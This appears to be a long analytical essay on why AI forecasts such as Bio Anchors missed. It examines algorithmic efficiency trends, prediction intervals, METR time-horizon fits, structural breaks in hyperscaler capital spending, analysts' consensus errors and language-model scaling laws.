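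### Six image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, examined how much less training compute newer networks need to match the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. They compared 15 later designs, mostly by retraining open-source versions. Six networks, including AlexNet, held the efficiency record at some point.

| Network | Year | Compute saving over AlexNet |
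|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 |

The compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

The same paper has faster rates for other tasks. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. For the board game Go it fell eightfold in about a year, and for the video game Dota 2 fivefold in two months. Hernandez and Brown cautioned that the Go and Dota 2 gains each came mostly from one research group over a short time, and that they had few data points on few tasks overall. They also thought the image record probably understated progress on the most advanced systems, partly because measuring from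 AlexNet leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible.

### What a fitted range leaves out

To turn such a record into a forecast with a range, a forecaster can fit a straight line to the logarithm of the saving. If we count savings in doublings, the slope of the line is the number of doublings per year. The prediction interval for a future year t* is

ŷ* ± c · s · √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

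Here ŷ* is the height of the line in year t*, n is the number of points, tᵢ are their years and t̄ is the average year. The scatter s is the square root of SS/(n − 2), where SS is the sum of the points' squared distances from the line. The multiplier c comes from Student's t distribution and is 2.13 for a 90 percent range with six points. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new observation, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further ahead the forecast is.

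For the years and savings in the table, the slope is 0.745 doublings a year, or one doubling every 16 months, and s is 0.40. The 90 percent range for the slope is 1.5-fold to 1.9-fold a year. For 2025, the line predicts a saving of about 970-fold over AlexNet, with a prediction interval of about 330-fold to 2,900-fold.

If progress had been threefold a year after 2019, the saving would have reached about 32,000-fold by 2025, eleven times the top of that interval. The threefold rate is twelve standard errors above the fitted slope, so anyone who trusted the fit and its standard error would have called that rate practically impossible.

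The interval is this narrow because the formula measures only scatter around the line. It assumes that the line continues and that the thing being forecast follows the same line as the sample, and it adds no width for the chance that either assumption is wrong. The formula also treats the six errors as independent, although all the savings share the same AlexNet run as their baseline. Hernandez and Brown point out that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its makers had stopped there, the total saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. That choice shifts the other five points together, so it barely affects the scatter.

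The choice of task matters far more. The rates in the image and translation records differ by about 1.2 doublings a year, or a factor of about 170 over six years. The prediction interval for 2025 allows for a factor of three in either direction. A forecaster could account for differences between tasks by adding h²τ² to the variance, where h is the number of years ahead and τ is the standard deviation of growth rates across tasks. Only two records are longer than a year or so, so τ would be little better than a guess, but almost any value consistent with those records would make this term much larger than the rest of the formula.

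### Cotra's adjustment

Cotra lengthened the 16-month halving time to 2 to 3.5 years, for reasons Astral Codex Ten quotes. Many researchers can directly optimize image classification, a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, but nobody can directly optimize the training of a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She also had AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's summary of Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six older fields, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Hadshar notes that Cotra gave the slowest rates to hypotheses with a low compute requirement because she thought they left less room for improvement.

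The argument about direct optimization is reasonable in general, but it fits this record badly because researchers were competing for final accuracy, and hardly any were trying to reach AlexNet's level with little compute. Hernandez and Brown give this as one reason their figure might be too low, noting that only AlexNet itself had been tuned for AlexNet-level performance.

We can separate the effect of the adjustment from the effect of the record by comparing annual rates. A halving time of 16 months is about 1.7-fold a year, compared with Cotra's average of about 1.3-fold and the later estimate for language models of about 3-fold.

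| Step | Ratio | Logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's adjustment, from 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.29 | 0.26 | 31% |
| Choice of record, from 1.7 to 3 | 1.78 | 0.58 | 69% |
| Whole gap, from 1.3 to 3 | 2.31 | 0.84 | 100% |

So even if Cotra had copied the 16-month rate, most of the error in this input would have remained. If the true rate is sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the adjustment's share of the error drops to 17 percent.

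The adjustment mattered more for the date than its 31 percent share suggests. The rough calculation gives 2052 with all of Cotra's growth rates and 2036 with threefold algorithmic progress. With the unadjusted 16-month rate, it gives about 2045, so dropping the adjustment would have removed about seven of the sixteen years between those dates. However, if we correct the record first, dropping the adjustment removes only about three years.

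The XPT superforecasters' answers imply halving every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030, but this isn't an independent check, because the superforecasters were extrapolating the same ImageNet record.

### Why the record ran slow

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains. Progress at the frontier of AI is faster, he says, because many gains remain to be found.

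The subject matter alone is probably not the reason. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, also studied image classification, but they fitted performance to both compute and year instead of holding it at AlexNet's level. They found that effective compute doubled every nine months, almost twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown had found, with a 95 percent interval of 3.6 to 25 months. That interval includes both Hernandez and Brown's rate and the threefold rate. The paper came out two years too late for Bio Anchors to use.

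Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, offer scale as an explanation. They trained small language models and removed improvements from the past decade one at a time. The largest was the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they couldn't test brought the total reduction to about 76-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 1.5-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI study of published language models had found a 22,000-fold reduction over the same period.

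To account for the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Suppose that the error above some unavoidable minimum is A·C^(−α) for the old design and B·C^(−β) for the new one, where C is compute and β is larger than α. If we set the two errors equal and solve for the saving, we get

compute saving = constant × C^(1 − α/β)

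where C is the compute the old design would need. Since β is larger than α, the exponent is positive. The saving keeps growing as training runs get bigger, even if nobody improves the new design at all.

When the results are extrapolated to the 2023 scale of about 10²² FLOP, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data, reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes reduce it by a further factor of 2.6. Together they reduce it about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the reduction comes from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, the two changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute.

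This could explain why the image record showed slow progress. Hernandez and Brown kept performance fixed, so each new efficiency record needed a smaller training run than the last. By their figures, AlexNet took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and EfficientNet about 5 × 10¹⁷, while frontier runs were growing toward GPT-3's 10²³. If image classifiers behave like language models in this respect, the method measured progress at the scale where it is smallest. The same effect may also explain the 61-fold gain in translation, which comes from comparing an LSTM system with a Transformer. A short record shows much faster progress if it happens to include a change like that.

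The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that as compute grows, the saving from one modern type of Transformer rises 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM but stays at a factor of two relative to an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster could measure rapid progress against an old baseline long after progress relative to current models had stopped.

The extrapolation to frontier models is the weak point. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. One reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists recent techniques that the experiments left out, including several that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published. That is a fair objection to using the results for the newest models, but it matters less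 for 2012 to 2023, the period they cover.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count any reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, including reductions due to better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of this progress, though he sees signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more. Developers now filter web text heavily and add synthetic data (text written by other models).

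Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest data and recipe reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, compared with the 44-fold reduction expected from multiplying the separate gains. Gains measured separately also didn't fully add up in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

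Their scores came from fairly easy tests, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. Gundlach and colleagues attribute at most a factor of three to data, but they ran no experiments on datasets. Neither result establishes the contribution of data at the frontier.

Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, complicates the measurement further. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its parent model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the parent. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability but doesn't help a developer reach a new capability first, so a forecast of the first transformative model should mostly exclude it. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models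 from their data and still got sixfold a year.

| Source | Scale | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1.5 |
| Patel and Han | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 5 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | about 10²² FLOP | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | frontier models | 6 |

The three small-scale measurements are close to each other, although they cover different tasks and years. Hernandez and Brown may have had the rate about right for small models. The higher figures come from extrapolation or from comparing released models, where better algorithms and more compute arrive together and their effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test whether their rate depends on scale, so they assumed it doesn't.

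Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of tenfold a year with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50, and its author says the numbers might change from one day to the next. The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, while the top of the 90 percent range for the line through six image classifiers was only 1.2 times the bottom. The wider range is much more believable, but Cotra's 1.3 is still below its lower end.

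Forecasters multiply physical compute by an algorithmic gain, which treats the two as separate. If much of the gain depends on scale, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. A range fitted while compute was growing fourfold a year would then be a poor guide to a period when compute grows at a different rate.

### A short record that ran fast

Short records can also give a rate that is too high. OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Hadshar gives 3.6 months and notes that later analysis with more data found about six months. Compute grows 11.5-fold a year if it doubles every 3.4 months and fourfold a year if it doubles every six, so after five years the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 200.

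The 2018 trend covered a 300,000-fold increase in training compute. Moore's law accounts for only about eightfold growth in six years, so the remaining factor of nearly 40,000 came from higher spending and running many chips at once. Developers could grow that fast because they had started from very small runs. A prediction interval around the trend line would not have accounted for the cost of continuing.

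Cotra cited this trend as consistent with her forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025, which was, if anything, too high. Her report thus relied on two short records, one showing too fast a trend and the other too slow.

### Where the trend starts

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks, mostly in software, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the horizon's doubling time for three starting years.

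| Models released since | Doubling time | METR's interval | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9 |
| 2024 | 89 days | none given | 17 |

The interval for the fit starting in 2019 comes from an earlier version of the task set. It doesn't overlap with the interval for the fit starting in 2023, even though the later models appear in both. METR calculates its intervals by resampling tasks and runs, so they show how much the doubling time might change with different tasks or runs. They don't cover the choice of starting year, which matters more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that adding the uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half.

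It isn't obvious which start date a forecaster should use when fitting a trend. METR's first report, in March 2025, mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, but only six data points supported it, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Ignoring so few points would have been defensible but wrong, as later estimates showed. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. Five months later, METR estimated 89 days for the period since 2024, partly because it had changed its tasks. The old tasks gave 109 days.

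Statistical tests for a break in the trend help only a little. When Ho and colleagues tested their own capability scores for a break, they found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled around April 2024. But on simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38 percent of the time.

Some of the speed-up may also come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By METR's estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. A trend that starts in 2023 or 2024 therefore includes this easy stretch, which would make growth look faster than it was.

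Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in late 2025. Extending the trend from there by a year gives about 19 hours if the trend is fitted to data from 2019 onward, and 93 hours if it is fitted to data from 2024 onward. METR's tasks can't be used to tell which prediction was closer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and by November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that capabilities had become harder to measure.

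## The rise in AI investment after ChatGPT

The choice of starting year matters most when a series changes its growth rate partway through. The growth rate of AI investment changed at some point after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a popular explanation for the missed forecasts is that nobody could have extrapolated this change from earlier records. That explanation fits the total investment of the large technology companies well, but it fits poorly for the cost of the largest training run, which is the spending input in Bio Anchors and similar models. That cost was already rising quickly, and its growth has not clearly sped up.

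### Structural breaks

A structural break, or regime change, is a lasting change in the process that generates a series, so that its past no longer describes its future. In the simplest model, a quantity y grows at one steady rate until year τ and at another afterward. On a logarithmic scale, this gives two straight lines that meet at τ:

ln y = a + b·t, up to year τ

ln y = a + b·τ + b\*·(t − τ), after year τ

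Here b is the old growth rate and b\* the new one. A forecast that extends the old trend line is too low by a factor of e^((b\* − b)h) after h years. If growth rises from 20 to 70 percent a year, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.4 after one year, 2 after two years and 2.8 after three. If y instead doubles once and then grows as before, the old line stays too low by a factor of two, as it would with an out-of-date starting value.

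The econometrician David Hendry and his co-authors have studied how such shifts make forecasts fail. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, start from a series that tends to return to a long-run average. If we apply their model to a growth rate g, it becomes

g(t) = μ + ρ·(g(t−1) − μ) + random error

where μ is the average growth rate and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of any departure from the average that lasts into the next period. The forecast for h periods ahead is μ + ρʰ·(g − μ), with g the latest growth rate, so it slides back toward μ as h increases. Suppose the true average has moved to μ\* and growth is already there. The expected error is then

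(1 − ρʰ)·(μ\* − μ)

which starts small, approaches the full size of the shift and always has the same sign. If ρ changes but the average doesn't, Castle and colleagues find no systematic error. So a run of misses on one side suggests that the average itself has moved.

Castle and Hendry, in *Can Economists Forecast the Future?*, use the term "hedgehog graphs" for charts in which each new forecast starts at the latest figure and heads back toward the old level, so the forecasts stick out from the line of actual values like spines. Their examples are official forecasts of UK productivity and euro-area inflation. In their view, forecasters can rarely predict a large shift, but they can avoid repeating the error afterward by dropping the old average and extrapolating from recent data. Forecasts made this way are noisier and tend to overshoot at turning points.

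### Investment by the hyperscalers

Hyperscaler capex is the first series to check. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* has yearly totals. The 2026 figure is partly an estimate, although the chart labels it as actual.

| Year | Capex | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | 35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | 21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
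| 2024 | $241 billion | 56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 87% |

The companies' spending grew by an average of 17 percent a year from 2020 to 2023 and 72 percent a year from 2023 to 2026. If the earlier rate had continued, they would have spent about $245 billion in 2026, less than a third of the actual figure. Three years is a short record, though, and 2023 may have been unusually weak. Growth from 2020 to 2022 averaged 28 percent, and extending that rate from 2022 gives $427 billion for 2026. Spending exceeded the earlier trend either way, but by how much depends on whether 2023 counts as a normal year.

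Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that hyperscalers' capital spending has grown 70 percent a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, reaching nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. This total is higher than Vanguard's partly because it includes new finance leases. A growth rate measured from GPT-4's release can't show that the trend broke then, and in Vanguard's yearly totals the break comes in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

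AI chip sales rose before total capex did. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capex was flat in 2023, so companies probably moved money from ordinary servers to AI chips before they raised their budgets. A forecaster watching only total capex would have missed the first year of the boom. The method in Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) also misses it, because it counts hyperscaler capex above the 2022 level as AI investment, and that figure is slightly negative for 2023.

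AI investment was still accelerating in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $515 billion of capex by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the first nine months of the year. More than $210 billion of that came in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, also includes Oracle and SpaceX, and finds that the six companies' quarterly capex has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT's launch and threefold since the start of 2025. Their capex therefore grew roughly 50 percent a year from the launch through 2024 and almost 90 percent a year since, so a single growth rate does not quite describe the period after the launch.

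### Investment by all US businesses

Klein also reports that spending by all US businesses on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings was 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a stable average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. This near doubling after a long stable period is close to a textbook case of the shifts Hendry describes.

Most of the increase came after the end of 2024, so the break is later here than in hyperscaler capex. A delay makes sense because a few companies' purchases take time to stand out in a national total and some of their data centers are abroad. Business investment in software has kept growing at its pre-ChatGPT pace.

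### The largest training run

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs had been growing by a factor of 2.4 to 3 a year. If the investment boom had disrupted this trend, later runs should lie well above it.

The best later data point is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI lists its training run as the largest known, and estimates that it took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and cost about $490 million. Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways, from rental prices and from electricity plus the depreciation of purchased chips, and the results agree.

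GPT-4 cost $40–78 million to train in August 2022, depending on the method. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, training costs therefore grew about 1.9-fold a year at rental prices and 2.2- to 2.4-fold a year on owned chips, which is at or below the old rate. If costs had tripled every year after GPT-4, a training run would have cost between $1 billion and $1.9 billion by the time of Grok 4.

Two training runs are a weak test of whether there was a break in the trend. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 relies on vague public statements by xAI, and another developer may have spent more without outsiders knowing. But a hidden run would have to be several times more expensive to show a clear break, and nothing in the published figures suggests such a run.

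Investment took off without a similar acceleration in the cost of the largest training run for two reasons. First, that run is a tiny part of total investment. Grok 4's cost was about a thousandth of hyperscaler capex in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, and those developers also need compute for experiments and for serving customers. Second, the cost of the largest run was already growing much faster than capex. Even after capex growth sped up, it was slower than the growth in training costs had been for years.

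The boom may still have affected training. The compute used in a single run can't grow faster than the world's supply of chips forever, and Epoch AI argues that the total compute build-out would have to accelerate for scaling to continue. Without the extra investment, the old trend might have slowed. In that case, a forecaster who extrapolated the trend in 2020 would have been right partly because of a boom that the forecast did not include.

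### Cotra's $1 billion run

Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025. That is about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4, which exceeded her conservative figure of $300 million. If Dario Amodei was right that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a run in 2024, her forecast may have come true a year early. Either way, she came much closer than the XPT superforecasters did.

She came even closer on compute. In 2020 she forecast that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so a $1 billion training run would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. She overestimated the spending by a factor of two and underestimated what each dollar would buy by a factor of about 2.5, so the two errors nearly canceled.

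Her 2022 revision would have made this result less accurate. At her corrected price of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys almost eight times as much compute as Grok 4 used. She had by then lowered the probability of a $1 billion run, so this was not exactly her new forecast. But the calculation shows how correcting one input can make the product less accurate when another input has an error in the opposite direction.

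### The analysts' record

Capex forecasts were too low because of the break in trend after ChatGPT. The usual benchmark is the consensus, the average of financial analysts' published estimates. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the consensus implied growth of roughly 20 percent at the start of both 2024 and 2025. Actual growth exceeded 50 percent in both years.

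The estimates for 2026 were also too low, and analysts kept raising them.

| Date | Consensus for 2026 capex |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $314 billion |
| October 2025 | $465 billion |
| December 2025 | $527 billion |
| March 2026 | $667 billion |
| August 2026 | $794 billion |

The first figure is calculated from Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, which put the consensus in late 2025 at $518 billion, 65 percent above its level at the start of that year. The March figure comes from Longport's *$667 billion frenzy! Giant AI spending approaches its peak*, and the others from Goldman Sachs. The group of companies may vary a little between sources, but not by enough to explain a rise of two and a half times in under two years.

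After the first year, the much simpler method of assuming that the previous year's growth rate will repeat would have been more accurate than the consensus. The next table compares the two. The simpler method is a crude version of Castle and Hendry's remedy. For 2024 and 2025, the analysts' column applies 20 percent growth to Vanguard's total for the year before.

| Year | Analysts | Last year's growth repeated | Outcome |
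|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $185 billion | $149 billion | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $289 billion | $377 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 | $527 billion | $718 billion | $777 billion |

The rule was less accurate than the analysts in 2024, when the break first showed up in the totals, but far more accurate in the next two years. Epoch AI's trend line, which projected $770 billion for 2026, was more accurate still. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that first-quarter spending was $156.1 billion, against a February projection of $155.1 billion.

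### Why analysts adjusted slowly

The miss for 2024 is understandable, because the last full year of data showed a small decline in spending. That decline doesn't explain the later misses, because by then spending was clearly growing fast.

Analysts seem to rely heavily on guidance, the forecasts that companies give for their own spending. Before the companies reported their results for the last quarter of 2025, the consensus forecast for 2026 spending was about $540 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta then gave plans totaling at least $640 billion, according to Fitzgerald, who estimated Microsoft's figure himself. By March, the consensus had risen to $667 billion, which on a logarithmic scale closed a little over half of the gap to August's $794 billion. The guidance was also too low, which accounts for the rest of the gap. By July, the four companies were planning to spend $720–745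 billion.

Companies have a reason to raise their spending plans gradually. Alphabet's shares fell 7 percent the day after it announced in July that it might spend $205 billion, according to *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026). Companies usually give no figures in their guidance for the following year. In October 2026, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet said its capex would "increase significantly".

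When companies give no number, analysts have tended to choose one close to the old growth rate. Hyperscaler capex grew 75 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Goldman Sachs reports that analysts then expected growth to fall to 49 percent in the next quarter and 25 percent by the end of 2026. Hendry's model, with an average of 20 percent and a ρ of 0.53 per quarter, gives 49 and 22 percent. The forecast decline is gradual partly because year-over-year growth includes quarters that companies have already reported, but its end point is close to the growth rate from before the boom. Analysts made a similar forecast in June 2026, when the consensus in a Goldman Sachs report quoted by the Danish newsletter Økonomisk Ugebrev was that growth would fall from 84 percent in 2026 to 22 percent in 2027.

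Some of analysts' bias toward low estimates predates the boom. Barron's found that they had raised their estimates of five hyperscalers' capex for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183 percent since first publishing them, compared with an average upward revision of 33 percent over the past decade. Anyone who had checked that record could have added a third to the consensus without having any view about AI, which would have brought the 2025 forecast to about $385 billion, not far from the outcome.

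Analysts had reason to expect growth to slow. Epoch AI calculates that the hyperscalers' cash from operations was growing about 23 percent a year while their cash spending on capex grew about 70 percent, which would put capex above cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more on capex than their operations brought in. Companies that pay for investment out of their own cash must eventually slow its growth to about 23 percent. The analysts were wrong to expect this immediately, because the companies still had years of spare cash flow to use up and could borrow afterward.

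Past investment booms would have been a better guide to how high spending could go. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs noted that AI capex was about 0.8 percent of GDP, while earlier technology booms had peaked at 1.5 percent or more. It concluded that hyperscalers might spend up to $200 billion more in 2026 than the consensus of $527 billion. Even that upper figure of $727 billion was about $50 billion too low.

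The latest revisions are no longer all upward. In October, the research firm TrendForce raised its forecast of 2027 capex growth at nine American and Chinese companies from 50 to 60 percent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That month, however, Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. In November, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower growth in new revenue at AI developers, tighter financing and delays to American data centers. In December, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its capex forecasts by 11 percent for Microsoft and 2 percent for Amazon, according to the Chinese financial news report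 *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40%* (中财网, 2026).

If growth is now slowing, the simple rule will fail in the way Castle and Hendry warn about. Repeating 2026's growth gives about $1.45 trillion for 2027. The consensus in Vanguard's chart is $1.1 trillion for that year, with almost no growth from then until 2030.

### Competition, revenue and cheap capital

One explanation for the rapid rise in spending is that each company feared being left behind. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Silicon Canals, which quotes him, adds that when every competitor reasons this way, total spending grows before anyone has proved that the demand exists.

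A standard result about stocking goods shows how much a company should build when shortages and surpluses have different costs. If each unit of missing capacity costs the company u and each unit of idle capacity costs it o, it should build until the probability that its capacity will cover demand is u ÷ (u + o). If a shortage costs four times as much per unit as a surplus, the company should build enough for the 80th percentile of possible demand. Greater uncertainty about AI would then raise spending even if expected demand stayed the same, and an analyst who estimated capex from expected demand would underestimate it.

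The second explanation is that customers were already paying for generative AI. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) estimates that it was adding about $50 billion a quarter to the revenues of 20 large cloud and internet companies by mid-2025. But these companies also raised the share of revenue they spent on capex, from under 9 percent in 2021 to over 16 percent in the first half of 2025. At 9 percent, their revenue of $720 billion in the second quarter of 2025 would have supported about $65 billion of capex, roughly half of the $127 billion they spent. Revenue growth up to then explains only part of the rise in capex, and the companies spent the rest because they expected future sales.

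By late 2026, the evidence of demand was much stronger. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year and that Microsoft still couldn't meet demand. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was largely sold out through 2027, and that prices for its older chips had risen 30 to 50 percent in a quarter. Those prices should have fallen if companies had simply overbuilt. But some of this demand comes from AI developers that depend on investors' money, so not all of it shows that final users will pay. This evidence also came too late to explain why spending took off in 2024.

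Cheap capital is the least convincing explanation for the start of the boom. Until 2026, the hyperscalers as a group could fund their capex from their own cash flow. If easy money had been driving business investment, software investment should probably have sped up too, but it didn't. Investors were also selective. Goldman Sachs found in late 2025 that they had moved away from AI infrastructure companies that were borrowing to invest while their earnings were under pressure.

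Capital matters more now that companies are running out of cash. Fortune (2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that the big technology companies would need yearly profits of over $1 trillion to keep earning the returns their investors are used to, more than twice what analysts expected for 2026. Recent forecast cuts are largest for companies that rely on outside money. Bloomberg Intelligence lowered its 2027 to 2030 forecast by about 40 percent for CoreWeave and other specialized AI cloud companies, compared with 2 percent for Amazon.

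## The scaling hypothesis and the capability expected from more compute

A company has little reason to pay for a training run ten times larger than its last one unless it expects a much better model. In 2020 many AI researchers doubted that the extra compute would produce one. Results published that year suggested that it would, and forecasters who gave them little weight went on to underestimate both AI's test scores and the cost of the largest training runs. Doubt about scaling can't explain the misses in Bio Anchors, because Cotra already assumed that more compute would keep producing more capable systems.

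### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that if a developer balances model size and data well, the loss falls as a power of compute:

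L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a fitted constant. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

The loss can't fall to zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

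L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Training takes about 6·N·D FLOP, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on less text. For a tenfold larger budget, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the disagreement partly to the training schedule in the earlier experiments, which made models trained on less text look worse than they could have been.

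To test whether a smaller model trained on more data would perform better, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute budget as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60 percent. The recommended way to divide compute between model size and data had therefore changed within two years, although the power law still held. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because its slope can differ between settings.

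### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

A model's loss is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives three-digit addition as an example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8 percent, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, every version of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent.

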